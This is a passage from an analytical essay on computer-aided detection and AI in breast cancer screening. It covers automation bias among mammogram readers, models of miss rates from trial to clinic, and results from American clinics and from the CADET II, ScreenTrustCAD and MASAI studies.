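| Cancer, not correctly prompted | −4.7 | −3.7 |
| Harmless, prompted | +12.3 | +4.9 |

Readers therefore missed more tumours when a cancer had no correct prompt, and lucky recalls cannot account for this loss. Prompts also led readers to mark many more harmless features, as a detection aid should. Encouragingly, readers judged the feature harmless in about three fifths of these additional markings. In the rest, they became suspicious of something they would otherwise have passed over. Correct prompts probably raised suspicion less than false ones because readers had already noticed most of the cancers.

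The forms do not distinguish tumours that readers overlooked from those they saw and dismissed, so the fall of 4.7 points could come from less careful searching or from readers dismissing a tumour they had noticed because it had no prompt.

### What readers said while they worked

The Edinburgh researchers on the project watched readers use the tool for about a month in total, both in the trial and in everyday screening. They filmed the sessions and asked readers to think aloud. Alberdi and colleagues summarised their findings in 2005.

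Readers wanted to know why each prompt was there. They would explain, for example, that the tool had marked a composite shadow, and then dismiss the prompt. Over time they formed an idea of the tool's habits and often said they had expected a particular prompt. Some of the prompts they confidently dismissed were correct.

Readers did not always follow instructions to use prompts only as a cue for attention. One reader, examining a woman with dense breasts and a feature that did not look like a mass, said she would probably have let the case go, "but seeing the prompt I'll probably recall". The researchers also saw readers use the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall. In both situations the reader has already noticed the feature, and the tool is influencing the diagnosis, which its designers did not intend.

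The trial's decisions show some sign of the same behaviour. When readers without prompts had chosen one of the two uncertain "discuss" options for a healthy case, they tended to move towards "no recall" when they saw the case with prompts. Some of that movement would happen on any second reading, since an uncertain answer on a healthy case is likely to be partly bad luck. But chance should also have moved uncertain answers on cancers towards recall, and Alberdi and colleagues found no such systematic shift.

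### Less looking, second thoughts or a higher bar

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for errors that people make with a computer's help and would not have made alone. The term comes from research on pilots in simulated flights, and later experiments with students found the same effect. The students knew that the automated aid sometimes failed and that their other instruments never did, yet many followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. Mammogram readers have no infallible instrument to check, so deferring to a computer is less obviously a mistake.

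Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, proposed three ways in which a reader might miss an unprompted cancer. The reader may search the images less thoroughly. They may notice the cancer but dismiss it because the tool has not marked it, which breaks the instructions. Or they may require stronger signs before recalling anyone because they know the prompts are still to come. In this last case the reader follows the instructions and may not realise that their threshold has changed.

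A higher threshold should make readers recall fewer women of every kind, as they did in Studies 1 and 2. In the trial, however, readers with prompts recalled fewer of the unmarked healthy women but slightly more of the marked ones, and in Taplin's study they recalled fewer cancers only when the cancers were unmarked. Readers in the trial and in Taplin's study seem to have responded to the missing prompt itself.

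Readers can also recall more cases when they use a tool. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 31 cancers that had gone undetected at an earlier screen, along with 89 healthy cases. With the software, their sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, while the share of healthy cases they recalled rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. The odds of recall rose by a factor of about 1.5 for both cancers and healthy cases. The radiologists could have got the same result by recalling more readily, without getting any better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

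It is harder to tell whether a missing prompt makes readers look less carefully or reconsider what they have seen. In 2004 Alberdi and colleagues thought it likely that readers sometimes paid less attention to images without prompts. A year later they wrote that they had found no evidence of this in the trial or the follow-ups, whereas the observers had seen readers use a missing prompt as a reason for their decisions. But thinking aloud is a poor test of attention, because readers can't describe the parts of an image they skipped.

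An experimenter could separate the three causes by having readers record a decision before the prompts appear. Cancers that readers first caught and then dismissed would show up as changed decisions. If readers missed more cancers in the first decision than they do when no tool is available, they would be either searching less or using a higher threshold, and eye tracking could distinguish the two.

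### When a blank image is good evidence

Whatever the mechanism, readers who treat a missing prompt as evidence against cancer are partly right. The counts of decisions in the 2005 paper imply that the tool left unmarked 21 of the trial's 120 healthy cases (17.5%) and between three and six of its 60 cancers (5% to 10%). Dividing the second percentage by the first gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.3 to 0.6. An unmarked case multiplies the odds of cancer by this ratio. The 2004 paper gives a higher share of unmarked healthy cases, which would make a missing prompt stronger evidence against cancer.

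In a clinic where nine in every thousand women have cancer, the chance of cancer falls to between three and five per thousand for a woman whose images have no prompts. It rises only to about ten per thousand for a woman whose images are prompted, because the tool marks nearly everyone. It would therefore be sensible for a reader to pay more attention to missing prompts than to prompts. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making*, call this "arguably" a rational strategy for healthy cases. In the trial, false recalls of unmarked healthy cases fell from 15.5% to 9.7%, which supports their view.

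The same ratio is misleading for a reader who has already found something suspicious. That reader needs to know how much a missing prompt says about a feature that looks like this one:

odds of cancer after no prompt = odds before × P(no prompt, if a cancer looks like this) / P(no prompt, if a harmless feature looks like this)

The numerator depends heavily on how difficult the cancer is. In the trial, the tool failed to mark between 9% and 18% of the 45 easy cancers and between 47% and 73% of the 15 difficult ones. These are ranges because the group of four cancers is uncertain. Nobody has published the denominator, but it is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the ratio is at least as large as the numerator. For a difficult cancer, a missing prompt should therefore cut the reader's odds of cancer by about half at most, and possibly by no more than a quarter. For an easy one, it could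 justifiably cut them to a fifth or less.

Readers form their opinion of the tool mostly on easy cancers, because those are the ones whose outcome they see. They then give a missing prompt too much weight in doubtful cases. They treat the tool as an independent second opinion, but it is not independent on these cancers, because they are difficult for both the reader and the tool, as earlier sections describe.

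Study 1 shows that the value of a blank image can change quickly. The tool left nine of the 30 cancers unmarked. The paper's table lists 18 of the 30 healthy cases as unmarked too, but its text gives the tool's specificity as 27%, which would mean only eight were unmarked. A blank image still halved the odds of cancer if the table is right, but gave no reassurance if the text is right. The readers had learned about the tool in the trial and had no way to know that the value of a blank image had changed.

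Whether readers should trust an unmarked image depends on the harm from the extra cancers they miss by doing so. For a thousand women, the trial's figures give about ten fewer false recalls among the unmarked healthy cases and 0.05 more missed cancers, or some 190 false recalls avoided for each extra cancer missed. But readers in the trial recalled 18% of healthy cases, about seven times the rate in the English programme. If the reduction in false recalls shrinks in proportion, and the harm is the seven percentage points that Taplin's group found, only eight or nine false recalls are avoided for each extra cancer missed. The programme already accepts about three false recalls for every cancer it finds, and probably many more for the last few cancers. Readers are therefore right to trust an unmarked image on the first estimate, but probably wrong to do so on the second.

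### The case against the word "over-reliance"

Safety engineers usually call such errors over-reliance or complacency and respond with more training. In the 2009 paper, Alberdi and colleagues argued that both words misdescribe what happens and so lead designers to the wrong remedy.

Complacency implies that the operator is at fault for being content and failing to check, but the readers in the City studies often mistrusted the tool. They complained that it marked obvious non-cancers and missed things it should have caught. They still relied on it for hard cases, when they had nothing better to go on.

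Some of the harm may not come from reliance on the tool. Readers have to examine each false prompt and like to explain it, which takes time and concentration away from the search. As a result, they may do worse even on cancers the tool has marked correctly. They may also find a correct prompt less credible when it is surrounded by obviously false ones, as with an alarm that goes off too often.

This last conjecture has had one small test. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?* reports an analysis of 201 cancers from a later British trial, in which readers using CAD had failed to recall 16 that it had marked correctly. The analysis found no link between ignoring a correct mark and the number of marks on the images, the size of the tumour or the density of the breast. With only 16 such cases, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

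The City group argues that even readers who use prompts well will miss some cancers they would have found without the tool. A screening service can investigate only so many women. When useful prompts lead readers to recall more women, some of them healthy, the readers have to be stricter about other cases. They may still miss fewer cancers overall, so it would be a mistake to call this over-reliance, and training readers out of it might do harm.

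A remedy for one mechanism may fail on another. Making readers commit to a decision before they see the prompts should prevent second thoughts, but it would not help a reader whose threshold has already risen, and the extra step would add to the time pressure that makes people search less.

The argument is stronger as a warning than as an explanation. Alberdi and colleagues drew the causes they proposed as a network of more than 20 nodes, based mostly on reasoning and earlier literature. They acknowledged that the network was probably incomplete and did not show the relative importance of each path. With so many paths, almost any result fits one of them. However, the calculations above support their main claim, since a reader can respond sensibly to a missing prompt on average and still miss difficult cancers because of it.

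### Teaching readers what a missing prompt is worth

If a missing prompt carries information, telling readers to ignore it is bad advice, and they may be unable to follow it. The City group suggested in 2005 that readers could learn a rule of thumb for roughly how much weight to give a missing prompt. They also proposed adding occasional fictitious cases with wrong prompts to readers' normal work, much as pilots practise for mechanical failures in a simulator far more often than they encounter them in flight.

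Any such rule would have to vary with the kind of feature. Taplin's group recommended training on the features CAD tends to miss, which are masses, asymmetries and distortions in breast structure. In the study of 31 previously undetected cancers, the software marked both clusters of calcium specks but only 16 of the 41 opacities. A missing mark should therefore do little to reassure a reader who is worried about an opacity. It may be more informative for calcium specks, but two clusters are too few to tell.

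Telling people a single figure for the tool's accuracy does not seem to work. *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions*, from the Psychonomic Society, describes a 2024 experiment by Melina Kunar, Giovanni Montana and Derrick Watson. More than 600 people without medical training had a short lesson and then looked for cancer in mammograms. The experimenters randomly assigned them to no CAD system or to a simulated one that was right on 33%, 66% or 83% of trials, and told some of them how accurate it was.

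People with more accurate systems missed fewer cancers. Knowing the system's accuracy did not change how many cancers people missed, but it raised false alarms with the two less accurate systems and reduced people's overall ability to tell cancers from healthy images. Kunar and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, but it could equally be under-reliance. Someone told that the system is right a third of the time may stop trusting it when it leaves an image unmarked, and start seeing cancer there. Deciding between these interpretations would require knowing whether the additional false alarms fell on marked or unmarked images. The participants were also novices with a few minutes' training, so they are a poor guide to what radiologists would do with the same information.

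Another approach is to show prompts only when the reader asks for them. Fierce Healthcare's *CAD on-demand improves reader interpretation* reports a study in which nine screening radiologists read 200 cases, once with ordinary prompts and once with the marks hidden until they queried a spot. The software then displayed any mark there, with a score for how suspicious it was. Sensitivity was 84% (67 of 80 cancers) with ordinary prompts and 91% (73 of 80) with queries.

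Six cancers is a small difference, and the comparison was with ordinary prompts, not unaided reading. But the design suits readers who, as the Edinburgh observers saw, want help judging features they have already found. Every image is also blank until the reader asks for help, so the lack of a mark no longer gives the reader a reason to stop looking.

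## From a trial to the clinic

A third of the cases in the British trial were cancers, compared with under 1% in screening, and the cancers were harder to detect than usual. The trial's miss rate is specific to those cancers and those readers, so an analyst forecasting for a clinic has to work out which parts of it apply there.

A reader's miss rate is the proportion of cancers the reader misses, so adding healthy women to the cases doesn't by itself change it. It depends on how many of the cancers are hard to detect. The rarity of cancer matters only if it affects how readers behave, and we can't work that out from a formula.

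### Changing the weights

To correct for the proportion of hard cancers, Strigini and colleagues keep the miss rate for each class of cancer and replace the trial's proportions with the clinic's. In their invented example, where readers using the tool miss 14.3% of easy cancers and 60.5% of hard ones, the share of hard cancers falls from 20% to 10%:

Trial: 0.8 × 0.143 + 0.2 × 0.605 = 0.235

Clinic: 0.9 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 0.605 = 0.189

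A fifth of the misses disappear, although neither the readers nor the tool has changed. Strigini and colleagues point out that this step requires only the reader's overall miss rate in each class, not the full model. Separate miss rates for cancers the tool marks and cancers it misses are needed when the tool changes as well.

The trial's mix also exaggerates the value of a better tool. If the tool missed a tenth as many hard cancers, readers would recall 18 more of every thousand cancers in the clinic, but 37 more in the trial, where their miss rate would fall from 0.235 to 0.198.

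The same arithmetic applies to the real tool. In the British trial, the tool marked 90% of the cancers that routine screening had found and 45% of those that screening had missed, or 75% overall. If screening had missed only one in ten of the cancers, the tool's sensitivity would have been 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.45, or 85.5%. Much of the gap between the tool's reputed sensitivity and its sensitivity in the trial could therefore come from which cancers the trial included.

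### Classes that are alike inside

Reweighting is safe if each of three rates is the same for all the cancers in a class: the tool's miss rate, the reader's miss rate when the tool marks the cancer, and the reader's miss rate when it doesn't. Strigini and colleagues note that weaker conditions would also be enough, and that it will often be difficult to establish with confidence whether any of them holds.

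A small change to their example shows how the forecast can go wrong. Suppose the hard class contains two kinds of cancer, which readers miss 40.5% and 80.5% of the time, and the trial had equal numbers of each, so the average is still 60.5%. If four in five of the clinic's hard cancers are the kind missed less often, the average there is 48.5%, and the overall miss rate is 0.177 instead of the forecast 0.189. The difference is 12 misses per thousand cancers, two thirds of the benefit the designers expected from their better tool. The forecast would have been right if the two kinds had occurred in the same proportions in the trial and the clinic, which is one of the weaker conditions.

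The tool's miss rate has to be uniform too, or shared difficulty within the class will pass for influence.

Alberdi and colleagues added a practical requirement in 2005. Analysts have to sort case-reader pairs by variables that predict performance well enough and that can be estimated in both the trial and the clinic before the tool is introduced. Difficulty as the City group measured it doesn't meet this requirement, because measuring it took 50 readers' decisions on each cancer, which no clinic has.

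Breast density passes the first half of the test because American radiologists record it routinely. In American screening records from 1998 to 2002, radiologists recalled 91.6% of cancers in the fattiest breasts and 69.0% in the densest, so their miss rates ranged from about 8% to 31%. Miss rates for individual cancers in the British trial varied much more, from zero to more than 80%. A density class therefore still mixes obvious cancers with nearly invisible ones.

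The time since a woman's last mammogram may also affect the miss rate. In the same records, sensitivity was 77.3% for women screened 9 to 15 months earlier and 88.4% for those screened at least 28 months earlier, probably because their cancers had more time to grow. Many American women are screened every year and English women every three years, so a miss rate from one country may not apply in the other.

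### Readers who expect few cancers

Suppose a reader sees a feature that multiplies the odds of cancer by ten. In the British trial the odds started at 60 to 120, so they rise to 5 to 1, an 83% chance of cancer. In a clinic with nine cancers per thousand women, the same feature gives a chance of about 8%. A reader who accounts for how rare cancer is should therefore want stronger evidence before recalling anyone in the clinic, and will miss more cancers as a result. Strigini and colleagues recognized that a large change in the frequency of cancer might alter the reader's miss rates themselves, which changing the weights cannot represent.

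Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested this with radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months they added 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases to the normal workload of an urban hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half were cancers. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the clinic than in the session. Because the cancers were the same, their difficulty can't explain the difference.

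Readers might behave differently in a trial than in the clinic for reasons other than the rarity of cancer. A special session differs from a working day in its pressure and consequences, and readers know they are being studied. The experiment also does not show whether rarity changes how readers respond to prompts, and forecasting a CAD tool's effect in the clinic requires knowing this.

Recall rates for healthy women suggest that the shift between trial and clinic can be large. The organisers of the British trial asked readers to decide as if they were single readers in the screening programme, but with prompts the readers recalled about 18% of the healthy cases. When single readers in England later used CAD in real screening, they recalled about 3%. If the whole difference came from readers wanting stronger evidence, and the odds of recalling a cancer fell by the same factor as the odds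 of recalling a healthy woman, sensitivity on the trial's cancers would drop from 76% to about 31%.

That figure is surely too low, because readers in a clinic also have earlier mammograms and medical records, which help them tell old harmless features from new ones. But the calculation shows how wrong a forecast can be if it changes the weights but assumes that readers behave as before. In the invented example, changing the mix moved the miss rate by less than five points.

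### Getting used to the tool

Readers use the tool for a few sessions in a trial but for years in a clinic. Strigini and colleagues thought that over time readers' miss rates could rise if they became more complacent about the prompts, or fall if they got better at spotting the tool's failures. Alberdi and colleagues expected readers in everyday practice to learn more about how the tool behaves than they could in a trial.

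In the handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues describe experiments in which people at first trusted an automated aid regardless of its reliability, then lost trust sharply once they noticed its errors. Mammogram readers see false prompts every day but few of the tool's misses, so experience is likely to make them sceptical of prompts but not of images without prompts. To catch hard cancers, they would need to be more sceptical of images without prompts and less sceptical of prompts.

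A slight drop in readers' care would be enough to cancel an improvement. In the invented example, the better tool prevents 18 misses per thousand cancers in the clinic, all of them hard cancers. If readers missed an extra two percentage points of the easy cancers, they would add 0.9 × 0.02, or 18 misses per thousand. Nobody could detect a two-point change in a reader who sees 45 cancers a year.

### What happened in American clinics

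American clinics adopted CAD before anyone had settled these questions. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a 2023 review, reports that Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, was paying for the software by 2002, and that radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms in 2008.

Fenton and colleagues published an early study of the results in 2007, and Alberdi and colleagues count it among the largest of its time. It covered 429,345 screening mammograms from 1998 to 2002 at 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado. Seven of the facilities began using CAD during those years, all with R2's ImageChecker, the product line used in the British trial. The next table compares those seven before and after they adopted CAD.

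| Measure | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Women recalled, per 100 mammograms | 10.1 | 13.2 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The increases in recalls and biopsies were statistically significant, but the gain in sensitivity was not, since only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. The odds of recall rose by a factor of about 1.3 both for women with cancer and for healthy women, as we would expect if radiologists had just become more willing to recall. Fenton and colleagues estimated that about 157 women were recalled, and 15 had a biopsy, for each additional cancer detected.

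This study compared the same clinics before and after they adopted the software, and something else may have changed at the same time. The women and the radiologists were similar in both periods, but the facilities that never adopted CAD don't show what these seven would have done without it. Fenton and colleagues calculated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms to detect a real effect on sensitivity.

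A later analysis came closer to that size. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, it covered 1.6 million mammograms taken at 90 centres between 1998 and 2006, and 25 of those centres used CAD for an average of 27.5 months. Where centres adopted CAD, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and sensitivity didn't change. The loss of specificity was a sixth of the earlier loss. Longer practice or newer software may have helped, or the seven original facilities may have been unusual.

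A further comparison, this time of digital mammograms, used data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, which pools American mammography records and links them to cancer registries. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 radiologists read 495,818 digital mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Neither difference was statistically significant, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per thousand mammograms either way.

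In this comparison, 107 of the radiologists had read mammograms both with and without CAD, usually because they worked at more than one site. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without, and after adjustment their odds of recalling a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). This is not strong evidence, because it comes from one subgroup among several, the interval nearly reaches 1, and clinics may have used CAD on women whose mammograms were harder to read. Still, the experiments on missing prompts would lead one to expect a loss of sensitivity.

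Leaving out the first three months of CAD use at each facility in the 1998 to 2002 data didn't improve CAD's results, and neither did leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD in the digital data. If radiologists learned to use the tool better, the benefit was too small to show up in the overall clinical results.

### One reader with CAD against two

Fiona Gilbert and colleagues instead tested whether CAD could replace the second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* reports their trial, CADET II. They randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, to a single reader with CAD, or to both, in the ratio 1:1:28. Nearly all the women had their mammograms read both ways, so the two methods could be compared on the same cancers.

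Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers and one reader with CAD found 198. Two readers recalled 3.4% of women and one reader with CAD recalled 3.9%, a statistically significant difference of about five women per thousand. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that a single reader with CAD could be an alternative to double reading.

The near tie hides a good deal of disagreement. According to NEJM Clinician, the 227 are the cancers detected at screening among the 28,204 women with usable results. If at least one of the two methods found each of them, the counts must divide like this:

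| | One reader with CAD found it | One reader with CAD missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers found it | 170 | 29 |
| Two readers missed it | 28 | unknown |

The methods disagreed on 57 cancers, a quarter of the total. They perform equally well on average but miss cancers in partly different women, which is the kind of diversity the City group was looking for.

The unknown cell, the number of cancers that both methods missed, matters more. The published sensitivities of 87.7% and 87.2% leave these cancers out, so they are too high. If the two methods missed cancers independently, the missing number would be about 29 × 28 / 170, or five. But both methods depend on human readers looking at the same films, and in the British trial the reader and the tool failed together more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The true number is probably well above five,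 and the only way to find it is to count later interval cancers.

CADET II also had no group with a single reader and no CAD, so it can't show what the software contributed. Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011), in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, cite a meta-analysis in which adding CAD to a single reader raised recalls without significantly raising detection, while adding a second reader raised detection. This makes the CADET II result look odd. One possible reason for the difference is training. CADET II readers had four days of it, including two spent simulating routine screening with CAD on a bank of old films.

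Yee reports in *Double readers top CAD in finding breast tissue deformities* that two readers were better than one reader with CAD at finding distortions in breast tissue, but worse at finding cancers that appeared as asymmetric densities. The same readers and software would therefore get different results in screening services with different proportions of these two types of cancer.

Guerriero and colleagues calculated that replacing the second reader with CAD would save £1,176 in reading time per thousand women, but that buying and running CAD and examining the additional women recalled would cost more. The net cost was £227 per thousand women in large screening units and £590 in small ones. If the difference in recall rates had been 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.5, CAD would have saved money in the large units.

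### Why the results differed from place to place

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from their design. Alberdi and colleagues list three studies that found significantly more cancers with CAD, including one by Freer and Ulissey with 12,860 patients. In that study the radiologists recorded a decision, looked at the prompts and then recorded another, so any cancer they added counted as a gain from CAD. But if radiologists raise their threshold because they know prompts are coming, their first decisions are worse than they would be without CAD, and this design can't detect the difference.

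The model accounts for some of the rest. Whether prompts help on average depends on how many of a clinic's cancers the tool marks and on how its readers respond to correct and missing prompts. The British readers gained 1.6 percentage points in sensitivity on cancers the tool marked and lost 2.3 on those it missed, so CAD raises their overall sensitivity as long as the tool misses fewer than 41% of cancers. In Taplin's American study, the gain was 0.4 points and the loss 7.3, so CAD helps only if the tool misses fewer than about 5%. A tool that misses one cancer in ten would raise the British readers' sensitivity by 1.2 points and lower the Americans' by 0.4. The estimates of these responses are imprecise, but they show that the same product can help in one place and harm in another without the studies contradicting each other.

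Analysing each class separately also helps explain a result that the totals hide. CAD software is good at marking specks of calcium, which are often the sign of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form of cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. After the seven American facilities adopted CAD, DCIS rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers they found, although the total hardly changed. In the digital records, DCIS detection was also higher with CAD, at 1.2 per thousand mammograms compared with 0.9 without. Many of these cancers grow slowly, so finding more of them may prevent fewer deaths than finding the same number of invasive cancers. A model that counts every miss equally doesn't capture this difference.

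Reweighting the British trial's results could not have predicted the rise in false alarms, the clearest harm in the early American data. In the trial, prompts raised readers' recall rate by 1.1 percentage points for healthy cases the software marked and lowered it by 5.8 points for healthy cases it left unmarked. For any mix of the two, the predicted change lies between a 5.8-point fall and a 1.1-point rise. In the seven American facilities, recalls of healthy women rose by 3 points.

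The American readers must have responded differently to the prompts. Radiologists who read no more than 2,000 mammograms a year interpreted about half of the mammograms at the seven facilities, while English guidance requires 5,000 a year. Less practised readers may find false prompts harder to dismiss. The model can represent such differences, since the reader's rates are among its inputs, but it offers no way to know those rates in advance. Strigini and colleagues' 2003 paper also considered only missed cancers and left the trade-off with false alarms for later work.

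### What became of CAD

The evidence was slow to affect American practice. In 2008, Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues still argued in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* that CAD would become increasingly important if designers dealt with some neglected problems. By 2012, radiologists were using it on 83% of the screening mammograms in the consortium's records, and it cost American healthcare an estimated $400 million or more a year.

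England's screening programme had not replaced its second reader with CAD by 2011, when Guerriero and colleagues reported their costs, and official guidance still requires two readers. According to the 2023 review, early enthusiasm for CAD gave way to the realisation that traditional software may bring little or no improvement in diagnosis.

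## How current AI screening divides the work

The CAD tools that American clinics adopted added marks to a reader's images but did not otherwise change the process. Newer AI systems are more accurate, and screening services also use them for new tasks. These systems use deep learning, in which a program learns what cancer looks like from a very large number of labelled images, and they score how suspicious each case is. A service can use the score to decide how many people, if any, will read the case.

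Screening services want AI partly because radiologists are scarce and partly because double reading still misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of 69.9% to 71.7% for the German programme, where two readers examine every case.

### Five arrangements and their formulas

Let a(x) be the probability that the AI misses cancer x by scoring the case too low to flag it, and h(x) the probability that an unaided reader misses it. (In earlier sections, a(x) was the reader's miss probability.) E[...] is the average over all cancers, weighted by how often each kind occurs, and A and H are the average miss rates of the AI and the reader.

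Start with double reading without AI. If the two readers are equally skilled, neither knows the other's opinion and either can trigger a recall, screening misses a cancer only when both of them do:

P(miss) = E[h²] = H² + var(h)

This is Eckhardt and Lee's result, with readers in place of programs. A service can instead put the AI in the second reader's place and keep the remaining reader blind to its output:

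P(miss) = E[a·h] = A × H + cov(a, h)

The AI is a better partner than a second person if this is smaller than H² + var(h).

A flag usually leads to a consensus meeting, where two readers decide together whether to recall the woman. If the meeting dismisses a flagged cancer with probability c(x), the miss rate rises by E[(1 − a·h)·c].

The AI can also sort cases, sending those it flags to two readers and the rest to one:

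P(miss) = E[a·h + (1 − a)·h²] = E[h²] + E[a·h·(1 − h)]

The last term represents the cancers missed as a result of saving work. The AI sent them to a single reader, who missed them, but a second reader would have caught them. The term cannot be negative, so sorting cannot detect more cancers than double reading unless it changes how people read.

If the AI clears low-risk cases and nobody reads them, its mistakes are final:

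P(miss) = E[a + (1 − a)·h] = A + H − A × H − cov(a, h)

The covariance now has a minus sign, because an AI miss makes no difference if the reader would have missed that cancer anyway. Services set the threshold for clearing a case much lower than the threshold for flagging one, so that a(x) is small for almost every cancer.

A safety net works in the opposite order. The reader decides first, and the AI raises an alert only if the reader has called a highly suspicious case normal. If r(x) is the probability that the reader rejects a correct alert:

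P(miss) = E[h·(a + (1 − a)·r)]

With no rejections this equals E[a·h], the rate for a blind second reader.

In the remaining, older arrangement, the reader sees the AI's marks. The sequential model gives a miss rate of E[(1 − a)·g + a·w], where g(x) and w(x) are the reader's miss rates when the AI has marked the cancer and when it has not.

The formulas that use h(x) assume that readers perform as they would without AI. This is plausible when the reader is blind to the AI's output, as with an independent second reader or the first decision before a safety net. Conditional independence then holds, although readers who count on the safety net may take less care. The assumption is doubtful when readers see the AI's marks or know that a case comes from the low-risk pile. When the AI clears some cases, the assumption's plausibility falls between these, because readers of the remaining cases know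 only that the AI did not clear them.

### The same accuracy with two different overlaps

Suppose 80% of cancers are easy and 20% are hard, and readers miss 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, or 20% overall. One AI has the same miss rates as the readers in each group. A second AI misses 20% of both the easy and the hard cancers. Both AIs miss 20% overall, but the covariance between the AI's misses and the readers' is four percentage points for the first AI and zero for the second. The next table applies the formulas, assuming that readers reject a quarter of correct safety-net alerts and otherwise read as they would without AI.

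| Arrangement | Cancers missed, AI with the readers' difficulties | Cancers missed, AI that finds all cancers equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, no AI | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| AI replaces the second reader | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| AI sorts cases into single or double reading | 11.6% | 10.4% |
| Safety net after a single reader | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| AI clears cases, one reader sees the rest | 32.0% | 36.0% |

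As a second reader, an AI that shares the readers' difficulties is exactly as useful as another person, while the AI that doesn't share them halves the misses. For clearing cases, the AI that shares the readers' difficulties is better. The rates in the last row are unrealistically high, since no service would clear cases with an AI that missed a fifth of cancers, but the ranking would also reverse at lower rates. A buyer can't tell which of these two products is better without knowing what job it will do.

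### A blind AI reader in Stockholm

ScreenTrustCAD is the clearest test of AI as an independent reader. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, report that two radiologists and an AI system from the South Korean company Lunit examined the mammograms of 55,581 women at one hospital, each without access to the others' results. If any of the three flagged a case, it went to a consensus meeting. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could count what each combination would have found.

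| Who read the case | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1,629 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 | 1,556 |
| The AI alone | 246 | 861 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 | 1,716 |

When the AI replaced one of the two radiologists, screening found 4% more cancers with slightly fewer recalls. The radiologist and the AI disagreed more often than two radiologists did, which led to 21% more flagged cases. Dembrower and colleagues take this as a sign that people and software respond to somewhat different features.

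The totals also show how the misses overlap:

| | AI flagged the cancer | AI did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one radiologist flagged it | 227 | 23 |
| Neither radiologist flagged it | 19 | unknown |

If the AI and the pair of radiologists missed cancers independently, both would have missed about two of the same cancers (23 × 19 / 227). The trial could not count these because women whom neither flagged had no biopsy. Dembrower and colleagues therefore say that the trial can compare how many cancers the arrangements find but can't give the sensitivity of any of them.

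Other studies allow a rough guess at how many visible cancers went unfound. In the control group of MASAI, another Swedish trial, 1.76 women per thousand had an interval cancer after double reading. At that rate, 98 of the Stockholm women would have had one. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, and the radiologists saw signs of cancer in 31%. Applying that share to the 98 gives about 30 visible cancers that two radiologists would have missed. The AI found at most 19 of these, so at least 11 visible cancers probably went unfound, compared with the two expected if errors were independent.

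The radiologists at the consensus meeting, who could see the AI's score and marks, may have missed some of them. They recalled 4.6% of the roughly 1,900 women whom only the AI had flagged. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they recalled 14.2% of the women whom a single radiologist had flagged. Yet 22% of the recalled women in the AI's group had cancer, compared with 3.4% in the single radiologist's group. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the radiologists at the meeting leaned towards dismissal because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing. If so, c(x) is highest for the cancers that only the AI flags, which are the cancers an AI is added to find.

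The researchers plan to look for interval cancers among the dismissed cases. They cannot compare interval cancer rates between arrangements because all the women were screened under the same one.

### One reader or two in southern Sweden

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used AI both to decide how many radiologists read each case and to mark suspicious findings. It randomly assigned 105,934 women, screened between April 2021 and December 2022, to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. In the AI group, a Dutch product called Transpara scored each case from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the cases that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7% that scored 10. Radiologists saw the score from the start and turned on the AI's marks after a first look. They were instructed to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false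 alarm.

The designers of MASAI wanted the AI to influence the readers. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain that they expected radiologists to recall less readily in the low-risk pile, where cancer is rare, and more readily in the high-risk pile. Evans and colleagues had found that readers miss more cancers when cancer is rare, and the MASAI designers tried to make use of the same tendency.

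The next table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

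| | With AI (53,043 women) | Double reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
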